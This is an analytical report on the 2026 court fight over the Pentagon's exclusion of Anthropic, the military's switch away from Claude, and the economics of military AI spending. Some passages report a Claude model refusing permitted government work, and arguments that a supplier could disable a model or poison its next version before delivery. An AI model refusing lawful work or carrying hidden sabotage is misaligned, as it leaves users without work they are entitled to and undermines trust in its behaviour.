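An agency that wants to exclude a supplier on this ground must normally notify the supplier first and give it a chance to respond. The agency head can postpone that step if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must then give notice as soon as practicable. The agency head must also find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing the risk, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency can then bar the supplier from its contracts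 and their subcontracts. The supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, and no other court may review the decision.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" an IT product |
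| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | In advance, unless the matter is urgent |
| Report to Congress | Must discuss the less intrusive measures considered | Not an issue in this case |
| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge set the designation aside, 27 August 2026 | Judges upheld the exclusion 2-1, 25 September 2026 |

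### The ruling in San Francisco

Anthropic challenged both determinations on 9 March, one in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit. In the San Francisco case it also challenged Trump's order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with defence contractors. On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction temporarily suspending all three measures in that case, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers. The government appealed, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled in its case.

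On 27 August Judge Lin gave Anthropic final judgment on almost all its claims without a trial, because she found no important facts in dispute. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings was the easiest issue to decide, because the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. They argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote, but Judge Lin replied that contractors had every reason to take a direct order from the head of the Pentagon at face value.

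She ruled that the 2010 law used for the designation covers hidden acts such as planting malicious code, which are quite different from openly refusing a contract term. She reasoned that if the law treated difficult or untrustworthy suppliers as adversaries, it would place no real limit on the Pentagon.

The evidence for the designation was also thin. It consisted of a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court detailed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn statement on 17 March but left it out of another statement a week later.

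The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude before delivering it. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version before use and controls when to install it. The lawyers also accepted that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic in particular.

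Judge Lin found procedural failures too. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered a less intrusive measure, and Hegseth did not discuss one in his six identical letters to congressional committees. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was then negotiating the contract, provided it instead. She also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting without giving the company notice or a chance to respond. For the due process holding, she relied partly on a D.C. Circuit ruling issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies.

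Judge Lin did not rule for Anthropic on every point. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she ruled in favour of several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

The D.C. Circuit was less receptive from the start, refusing on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

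Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Their reasoning on the statute rests largely on Claude's training. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model to prevent it from doing tasks the company disapproves of, and those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work for government users more than once. A recent dispute also concerned whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation that was under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

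This argument applies even if Anthropic cannot access a running system, because a refusal it trains into Claude before delivery stays in the model, and testing may not reveal every situation that triggers it. Rao had made a similar point at the May hearing, calling the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

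Judge Lin's order makes the two incidents look less serious. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model and not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency was dissatisfied. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, questioned Claude's role in it. No one at Anthropic tried to stop Claude's use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection. These facts weaken the claim that Anthropic was likely to obstruct the military, but they do less to answer the majority's concern about unpredictable behaviour.

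The harder legal question is whether a known restriction counts as manipulation under the 2018 law. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to other threats. The law's wording offers some support to both sides. "Any person" is broader than "adversary", so Anthropic need not be an enemy to be covered. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and Anthropic told the Pentagon about its limits and put them in writing.

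Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action, whatever its motive (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). She therefore did not need to decide whether the Pentagon had also violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

The majority also rejected the due process claim, finding that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to contest them. In urgent cases, the 2018 law allows notice and the chance to respond to come after the exclusion. It is debatable whether this case was urgent, since the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude and was still negotiating the day after the determination.

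### Punishment for speech or for refusing a term

Both courts accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the government's actions were serious enough to support a retaliation claim. They disagreed about what caused those actions.

Katsas pointed to the timing. The Pentagon gave Anthropic one of the July 2025 agreements even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when Anthropic finally refused the term. Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's insults about the company's "virtue-signaling", because Hegseth also complained at length about the refusal in the same post.

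Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. The two limits had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and the private talks had stayed polite. Officials first raised a supply chain risk after the disagreement became public, and they acted the day after Amodei's statement. Under Katsas's test, Anthropic had the burden of proving that its speech had caused the exclusion, while Judge Lin required it to show that speech was a substantial motive and then required the government to show that it would have acted anyway.

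Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract terms and publicly criticised the government, so the timing doesn't show which of the two led to the exclusion. Michael's memo is better evidence of motive. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on restrictive terms, and he listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a further reason. The contract dispute was probably enough to make the Pentagon drop Claude, but it is a much less convincing explanation for a ban across every civilian agency, or for an order to contractors that the government's own lawyers would not defend.

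### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition, in which Anthropic argues that the majority gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Judge Lin's.

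The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch. Three cases are limited evidence, and a rehearing might not change the result.

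In the meantime, the D.C. Circuit's decision keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts for Pentagon work. Judge Lin's ruling removes both the ban on unrelated business with defence contractors and the orders that several civilian agencies issued, but it doesn't give Anthropic a right to sell to any of them.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The best argument for the Pentagon is that decisions about war should be made by Congress and the president, who answer to voters, rather than by a company's chief executive. If each supplier could add its own limits, a commander might have to work out during an operation which company's rules applied to which part of a system. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that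 a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Ending Anthropic's contract alone might not have removed that uncertainty, because Claude also reached the military inside other companies' products. The government raised this point in San Francisco, but Judge Lin answered that Michael's memo had not mentioned it and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to offer ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

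Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could get what it wanted by buying elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the handover. A company that turns down a contract normally loses the contract without also being officially labelled a danger to national security. The government's behaviour also makes the label hard to take literally. Days before applying it, Hegseth threatened to treat Claude as essential to national defence, and in April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for cybersecurity.

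The accountability argument has another weakness when applied to surveillance. Government lawyers make the first judgement about what is lawful, often in secret, and courts may never review it. An "all lawful purposes" term therefore gives considerable discretion to the officials the law is supposed to restrain. Congress is better placed than a private company to limit that discretion, but it had not done so.

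These two positions are more compatible than they appeared in the public quarrel. Anthropic claimed no right to a Pentagon contract, and Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The government had a reasonable case for removing Claude from military systems if it could not accept the limits. Its case for calling the company a security risk was much weaker, and its lawyers would not defend telling contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

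### The effect on other suppliers

The clearest evidence so far concerns Anthropic's customers. Before the March injunction, defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and did not know what to do about products built with the help of Anthropic's tools. The associations supported Anthropic, but the government did not dispute that contractors had started to pull back.

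There is much less evidence that AI developers have become unwilling to sell to the military. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology trade group that had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one supported the Pentagon, which shows how widespread the worry is but not whether companies will act on it.

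The classified-network agreements that eight companies signed in May suggest the opposite. But the companies signed before the D.C. Circuit ruled, while Judge Lin's injunction was in force. The agreements also can't show how many smaller firms decided not to bid, or whether any of the eight gave up limits they would otherwise have asked for.

The majority's reasoning could also affect those eight. Developers commonly train leading models to refuse some requests, and the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. If trained restrictions and a loss of trust are enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could also exclude a supplier it later stops trusting. Accepting an "all lawful purposes" term lowers that risk but doesn't remove it, because the company's next model may still refuse a lawful order.

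## Keeping AI services running when a supplier is lost

In early March 2026 Anthropic was the only AI company with models running on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Forces fighting Iran were using Claude, mainly to summarise intelligence reports and find patterns in them. The Pentagon had just expelled Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, so it had to replace Claude during the war.

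Emil Michael said one reason for this single-source dependence was that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" by sending engineers to work alongside its customers more aggressively than its competitors did (Fortune, 2026).

### Ways to lose a supplier

The Pentagon has lost a leading AI supplier over a dispute at least twice. In 2018 Google chose to withdraw from Project Maven, an early programme for finding targets with AI, after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir took over the work (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). The government later forced out a second supplier, Anthropic.

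A developer that depends on investors could also become insolvent if they stopped funding it. An outage at a data centre could stop a service for hours or days without warning. A foreign company could buy the developer, and the government would then have to block the sale or stop trusting the product. A supplier can also fall behind its competitors, leaving the armed forces with a service that still runs but is worse than others they could have used. Michael raised this risk, saying that, regardless of what happened with Anthropic, it had been a mistake to rely on one model because the leader in AI changes every month.

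How quickly the service stops depends partly on where the model runs. Anthropic could not switch off the military's installed copy of Claude, so staff could keep using it while they looked for a replacement. If a model runs in the cloud, as OpenAI's models do, the service could end at once because of a technical failure or because the supplier refuses to continue. The move away from Claude therefore shows how long a planned replacement takes, and a sudden loss would probably be much more disruptive.

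### What replacing a model involves

Installing a different model takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, in which a source close to Palantir called the job "simple". Reworking everything that the military has built around the old model takes longer.

The new model first needs security approval for each classified system. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said even installing Microsoft Office on such a system takes months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one (Air Force Times, 2026).

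Developers then have to rewrite the prompts, or instructions, they give the model and rebuild the automated workflows and agents that use them. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of the prompts and workflows in the Maven Smart System. One person familiar with the system said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Other developers expected to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

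Each new combination also needs testing, because two models can respond differently to the same prompt. The Pentagon began such tests in early March with 25 experienced operators from five military commands around the world. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reported that the models gave different responses to identical queries, and that testers got the best results by adapting their prompts to each model. The Pentagon ran these tests on a separate platform from Maven, so they could not show how a model would perform inside Maven.

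Users also have to adjust to the replacement model. People who have worked with Claude for months know which of its answers to check, but the next model makes different mistakes. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worries that staff will keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the new ones. The risk is greatest just after the switch.

### The move away from Claude

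Hegseth's announcement of 27 February gave the department six months, until 27 August. On 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, set a limit of 180 days, ending on 2 September. A second memo on 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found the two memos almost identical, except that the second no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. Judge Lin had suspended the designation a week earlier, which may explain the change.

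Davies alone could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work with no viable alternative. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran to another model (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

The order was slow to reach contractors. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own version, which was less than a page long. On 9 July, its research laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove the products by 1 September. Even listing the uses was difficult, because software companies build on one another's products and a customer may not know that an application relies on Claude.

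Some staff also delayed the change deliberately. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle.

On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told reporters that all the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He didn't say whether the 90 per cent counted systems, users or tasks, and the remaining 10 per cent may have included the work that was hardest to move.

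On 20 October, Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. Measured against Davies's final date of 29 September, the Pentagon was at most three weeks late. But the claim may not cover the whole department. In June, Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's Mythos, and that a new presidential memorandum allowed waivers for such pressing needs.

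In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. But the reports they cite are from March, so this evidence doesn't contradict Michael's later account.

If the Pentagon finished by mid-October, the move took seven to eight months, much less than Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18. Saunders was talking about replacing a whole system, whereas the Pentagon kept Maven and changed the model inside it. An order from the defense secretary probably also sped up approvals that would normally have waited in a queue.

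### How well the replacements work

Michael said the transition had "been great" and that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Six months earlier, an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

Both could be right, since the models changed between March and September. Michael may also have compared a new ChatGPT with an ageing copy of Claude. He had a stake in the outcome because he had negotiated with Anthropic and recommended its exclusion, while the contractor was speaking for people who faced extra work. The Pentagon could settle the question by publishing its test results. An official said in May that it might, but declined to share any scores or interim rankings.

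Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no way for other software to call the models, no way to build agents and no connection to the user's inbox. A better model would not have fixed these problems, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the models than the time difference suggests.

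The Pentagon also gave up access to whatever Anthropic developed next. Some experts argued that Mythos was far ahead of its rivals, but The Star reported that Michael said in May he expected competitors to release something similar every month or two. If he was right, excluding the leading company only briefly delays the military's access to similar models each time. The National Security Agency's use of Mythos suggests that at least one part of the Pentagon did not want to wait for a competitor's model.

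### What a second supplier is worth

A simple calculation shows how much a government should be willing to pay for a backup. All the figures here are illustrative.

Expected yearly loss = chance of losing the supplier in a year × months needed to replace it × value of the service per month

Suppose the chance of losing the supplier in a given year is 10 per cent, replacement takes six months and the service is worth $50 million a month. The expected loss is 0.10 × 6 × $50 million, or $30 million a year. If a second supplier is ready and cuts the delay to one month, the expected loss falls to $5 million a year. The backup is therefore worth having if it costs less than $25 million a year.

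To be ready, the second model needs security approval, prompts that developers have already tested and staff who use it regularly. A signed contract alone could still leave a delay of close to six months.

The saving also depends on the second supplier still working when the first is lost. If a share *s* of the events that remove the first supplier would also remove the second, the backup helps only in the remaining cases and the saving falls to $25 million × (1 − *s*). The backup saves $20 million if that share is 20 per cent, $12.5 million if it is 50 per cent, and nothing if every such event would remove both suppliers.

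Two developers that rent the same cloud can go down in the same outage, and one shortage can slow both if they rely on the same chip maker. A government can find these links fairly easily before signing a contract, but a shared objection to some military use is harder to detect. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the case before the D.C. Circuit. A senior robotics engineer at OpenAI resigned in March over surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Neither company has refused to supply the Pentagon as a result, but Google's withdrawal in 2018 also began with objections from its employees.

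Michael's approach to contracts could strengthen this link. He said in the remarks Fortune reported that he wanted to give every company "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy. Identical terms make suppliers easier to swap, but one demand could then drive several away at once.

The calculation uses an average monthly value, which can understate the loss in wartime, when a month without the service does far more harm than in peacetime. It can also overstate the loss, because it assumes that none of the work gets done until a replacement is running. In practice, staff find slower ways to do the job, as some Pentagon staff did when they went back to searching data by hand in Excel after losing Claude. The 10 per cent probability is the least reliable number, because two disputes in eight years are too few to estimate it from.

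### What each remedy costs in capability

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes it as an order to quickly bring in the most advanced models from multiple vendors and to adapt the best open-source technology. MeriTalk reported that agencies had 120 days to change their buying procedures to comply. Tillipman read the memorandum as a response to dependence on single suppliers, but warned that it would have little effect until officials wrote it into individual contracts.

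The same memorandum makes agencies more likely to lose AI suppliers that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) says it requires agencies to end contracts with such companies, although MeriTalk's summary says only that agencies may do so.

| Remedy | When it helps most | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|
| Several vendors | One company refuses, fails or falls behind | Small if all are near the frontier |
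| Common interfaces | Another approved model is available | Loss of features that only one model has |
| Weights held in escrow | The developer goes bankrupt or is sold | The stored model grows out of date |
| Open-weight models run by the government | A developer withdraws or changes its terms | Some months behind the best closed models |
| Smaller defence AI firms | The task is specialised | Narrower tools, or reliance on another firm's model |
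| Models trained by the state | No company will supply on acceptable terms | Probably the largest gap |

Using several vendors may even improve capability, since the Pentagon expects different models to suit different missions. It also takes more money and effort, because each model needs its own approval, prompts and training. A common interface, which lets software send requests to any model in the same format, reduces some of that work. Developers would still have to adapt and test the prompts, because the interface can't remove the differences that the power users found.

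Under escrow, an independent third party holds a copy of the model's weights and releases it to the government if an agreed event occurs, such as the developer's bankruptcy. The contract would have to define those events carefully, because a developer would be unlikely to accept release after a dispute over how the government uses the model. The government would also need suitable chips, the software that runs the model and people who understand it. The weights would let it keep an old model working, but not develop the next one. An escrow copy would also give thieves another target. CSIS wrote in 2024 that developers of closed models were unlikely to share their weights with other vendors, even to maintain a military system.

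Open-weight models avoid that negotiation because the government can download a copy and keep it. CSIS added that several companies could then compete to retrain the model on government data and repair it. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that holding the weights frees a government from a vendor's policies and finances. That is largely true of a model the government already has, but it still depends on someone to publish a better one.

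In late 2026 the best open models are some months behind the frontier, so Grogan's claim that they have caught up does not hold. Grogan also notes that the leading open reasoning models come mostly from Chinese institutions. A military that rules out Chinese models has to accept a larger gap. The gap may hardly matter for summarising routine documents, but it would matter more in cyber operations, where an adversary could have the better model.

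Smaller companies gained attention as soon as Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, reported a surge of interest from officials and investors in Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees, and EdgeRunner AI. Demand also rose for Second Front, which helps technology firms meet the Pentagon's security requirements. These accounts come from the companies themselves and describe meetings and enquiries more than signed contracts. A firm of 19 people can't train a general-purpose model at the frontier. If it builds on a larger developer's model, the Pentagon's contracts with both companies may fail when that developer leaves.

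A model trained by the state would give the government the most control, but the state would have to match companies that spend billions of dollars on computing and pay very high salaries. Toh and Mullins make a more modest proposal, that the government rebuild its own ability to develop and maintain key parts of its AI systems, especially the data that models use, while still buying commercial technology where that makes sense. They accept that this would be inefficient at first and expensive to set up.

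Their case rests partly on Maven. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. The Pentagon replaced the model inside Maven within months, but replacing Palantir would mean moving the data, the targeting tools and the users' daily work to another platform.

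## Whether military spending can sustain a frontier AI company

The Pentagon can afford to keep several AI suppliers under contract, but it pays very little of each one's running costs. Commercial customers and investors pay the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend more in a week than one of the July 2025 agreements could bring in total.

### What the companies earn, spend and raise

Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation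 scheme. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. In November it raised about $81 billion more by selling shares to the public.

Most of that revenue comes from customers who pay by the amount of text and data the models process (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). About 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million over the past year (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure over the next two decades.

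OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its annualised revenue (a recent period's sales extended to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below the company's target. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. At that rate, the $130 billion on its balance sheet would last just under three years. It is also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Most of these figures come from anonymous sources, because OpenAI is still private and doesn't publish full accounts.

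The largest cloud companies, which supply much of the computing power, spend even more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned capital spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion, though not all of it is for AI. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In the third quarter alone the four spent more than $210 billion, which exceeds the $203 billion that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes for a full year of military research, development and testing.

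### One contract beside one share sale

Suppose the Pentagon spent the full $200 million ceiling of one July 2025 agreement over two years. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, gives $81 billion as the amount Anthropic raised in its share offering, so the contract would be worth:

$200 million ÷ $81,000 million ≈ 0.0025, or about 0.25 per cent of the offering.

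Even this comparison overstates the contract's value, because the Pentagon doesn't have to spend up to the ceiling and the company has to pay for the computing and staff that the work requires, whereas it can spend investors' money on whatever it likes. On the other hand, a company can renew a contract, while a share sale of this size may never happen again, so it is also useful to compare the contract with running costs. Anthropic's third-quarter expenses came to about $190 million a day, so the whole two-year contract would cover little more than one day of them, or less than two days of OpenAI's cash burn.

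Lockheed Martin gets 63 per cent of its sales from the Pentagon. For Anthropic to get the same share, at its third-quarter sales rate of $68 billion a year, the Pentagon would have to spend about $43 billion a year with the company, far more than it does now. That is roughly a fifth of the military research budget in the Senate committee's bill. Pentagon contracts at their present size therefore do not sustain Anthropic in the sense of keeping it in business.

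### What the Pentagon asked for in fiscal 2027

The Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the request into $1.1 trillion of ordinary annual funding and $350 billion of one-time money. The one-time money depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority.

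Headline figures for military AI often combine spending on models with spending on drones, or on computers that could run any company's model. CDO Magazine (2025) reported that the fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy". Of this, $9.4 billion was for aerial drones and most of the rest was for other uncrewed vehicles, while $200 million, or about 1.5 per cent, was for AI and automation technologies.

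| Fiscal 2027 request | Amount | What it would mainly buy |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems group (DAWG) | $54.6 billion | Drones and the software that coordinates them |
| AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion, including $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" | Computing infrastructure and military systems such as Maven |
| AI Arsenal initiative | $29.5 billion | Supercomputers and secure data centres |
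| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $4.2 billion | Computing infrastructure that the government owns |

The last three rows probably overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. MeriTalk reported the $58.5 billion figure, and FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal* reported the $29.5 billion. None of the amounts shows how much would go to companies that develop models. DefenseScoop reported that officials described buying a first fleet of AI chips and supercomputers for new data centres, so chip makers and builders would receive much of the money. Model developers might earn fees for models that run on those machines, but open-weight models could run on them too.

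These are also requests, and Congress had previously approved very little for the same purposes. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that only $1 billion of its new request was in the annual budget. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* found that Sovereign AI Infrastructure had received nothing in the previous two years and that its entire request depended on reconciliation. The one-time part of the DAWG request and the $46 billion arsenal total almost $100 billion, which is close to the $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" in the Pentagon's one-time request, so most of the arsenal money probably depends on reconciliation as well.

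The Senate committee recommended moving nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests, across all kinds of defence spending, into the annual budget. It proposed an additional $3 billion for DAWG, a large increase on fiscal 2026 but far below the $54.6 billion request. The committee's recommendations would still need to be enacted.

### Who needs whom

The largest AI companies get so little of their revenue from Pentagon contracts that they can refuse the Pentagon's terms and stay solvent, as Anthropic did. Extra orders also wouldn't rescue a company in trouble. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $12.5 billion short of its target, and a $200 million contract over two years would bring in $100 million a year, less than 1% of that gap. OpenAI's survival depends much more on its investors than on the Pentagon.

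The Pentagon can also end a contract, provided that other companies offer comparable models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June 2026, and that it had announced it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". Neither side therefore gains much leverage just by threatening to end a contract.

The government's stronger threats come from powers other than spending, such as export controls. The weekend before that announcement, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control. Limits on foreign sales can affect far more revenue than a Pentagon contract provides, so a company that doesn't need military money may still give way to the government.

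### Where government orders still count

An early government contract can decide whether a small company survives. A contract worth $100 million a year would be about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's current revenue, but it would transform a firm as small as Smack Technologies. Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that most defence technology firms need government contracts to earn a return on the large sums investors have put into them. Government demand can sustain such companies, but they mostly build applications and don't train frontier models.

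Multi-year commitments can persuade a supplier to build something it would otherwise consider too risky. The Pentagon uses them for missiles, agreeing prices and production rates years ahead, and the manufacturers invest their own money in new production lines. A similar promise could help an AI company justify a secure data centre or a permanent team of cleared engineers, neither of which has much use outside government. It would do less to finance training a general-purpose model, which the company would build anyway for its commercial customers.

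A military contract may also reassure other buyers, since a bank or a hospital can take the Pentagon's security approval as a sign that the product is safe to use. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which lost its approval. The company told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever won in court, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan). Anthropic had argued publicly that the designation covered only work on Pentagon contracts, but some customers with no such work still pulled back. Losing approval can clearly reduce sales, but it is much less certain that winning it increases them, because OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the same autumn that its models were replacing Claude in classified work.

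Government money matters most for products that exist only because a government orders them, such as Claude Gov. No commercial buyer needs a model tested for a secret military network. Government money is similarly important for protective tools that have too few paying customers ("Paying for defensive AI work").

### A yearly budget and models that last months

Pentagon officials start planning a budget well over a year before they can spend it. The president sends the request to Congress, committees in both houses revise it, and the houses have to agree on a final version before the fiscal year starts on 1 October. The fiscal 2027 overview is dated April 2026, too early for officials to have named Google's Neon model or Amazon's first open model in the request. Two months into that fiscal year, the companies had released both, within about two weeks of each other.

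Congress often misses the October deadline and passes a stopgap called a continuing resolution, which generally keeps spending at the previous year's level and prevents agencies from starting new programmes. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the military operated under a stopgap for all of fiscal 2025, for the first time in its history. Established programmes can continue under a stopgap but can't easily grow, while a new AI programme has no previous year's funding to rely on.

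One-time money makes this worse, because a stopgap doesn't extend programmes that Congress funded through reconciliation. Sovereign AI Infrastructure would face both problems, since it received nothing in fiscal 2026 and its whole request relies on reconciliation. Approved money can also be slow to reach suppliers. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only about half of the law's defence money, and a company waiting for an order might release several models in that time.

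Officials can avoid part of the problem by buying a service instead of a particular version of a model. A contract could set aside a sum each year for any approved model and let users switch to a newer one once it passes its tests. Research money offers similar freedom. A Pentagon official explaining the drone budget told DefenseScoop that drone innovation happens "in terms of weeks" and that research funds can buy equipment without tying the military to one fixed design.

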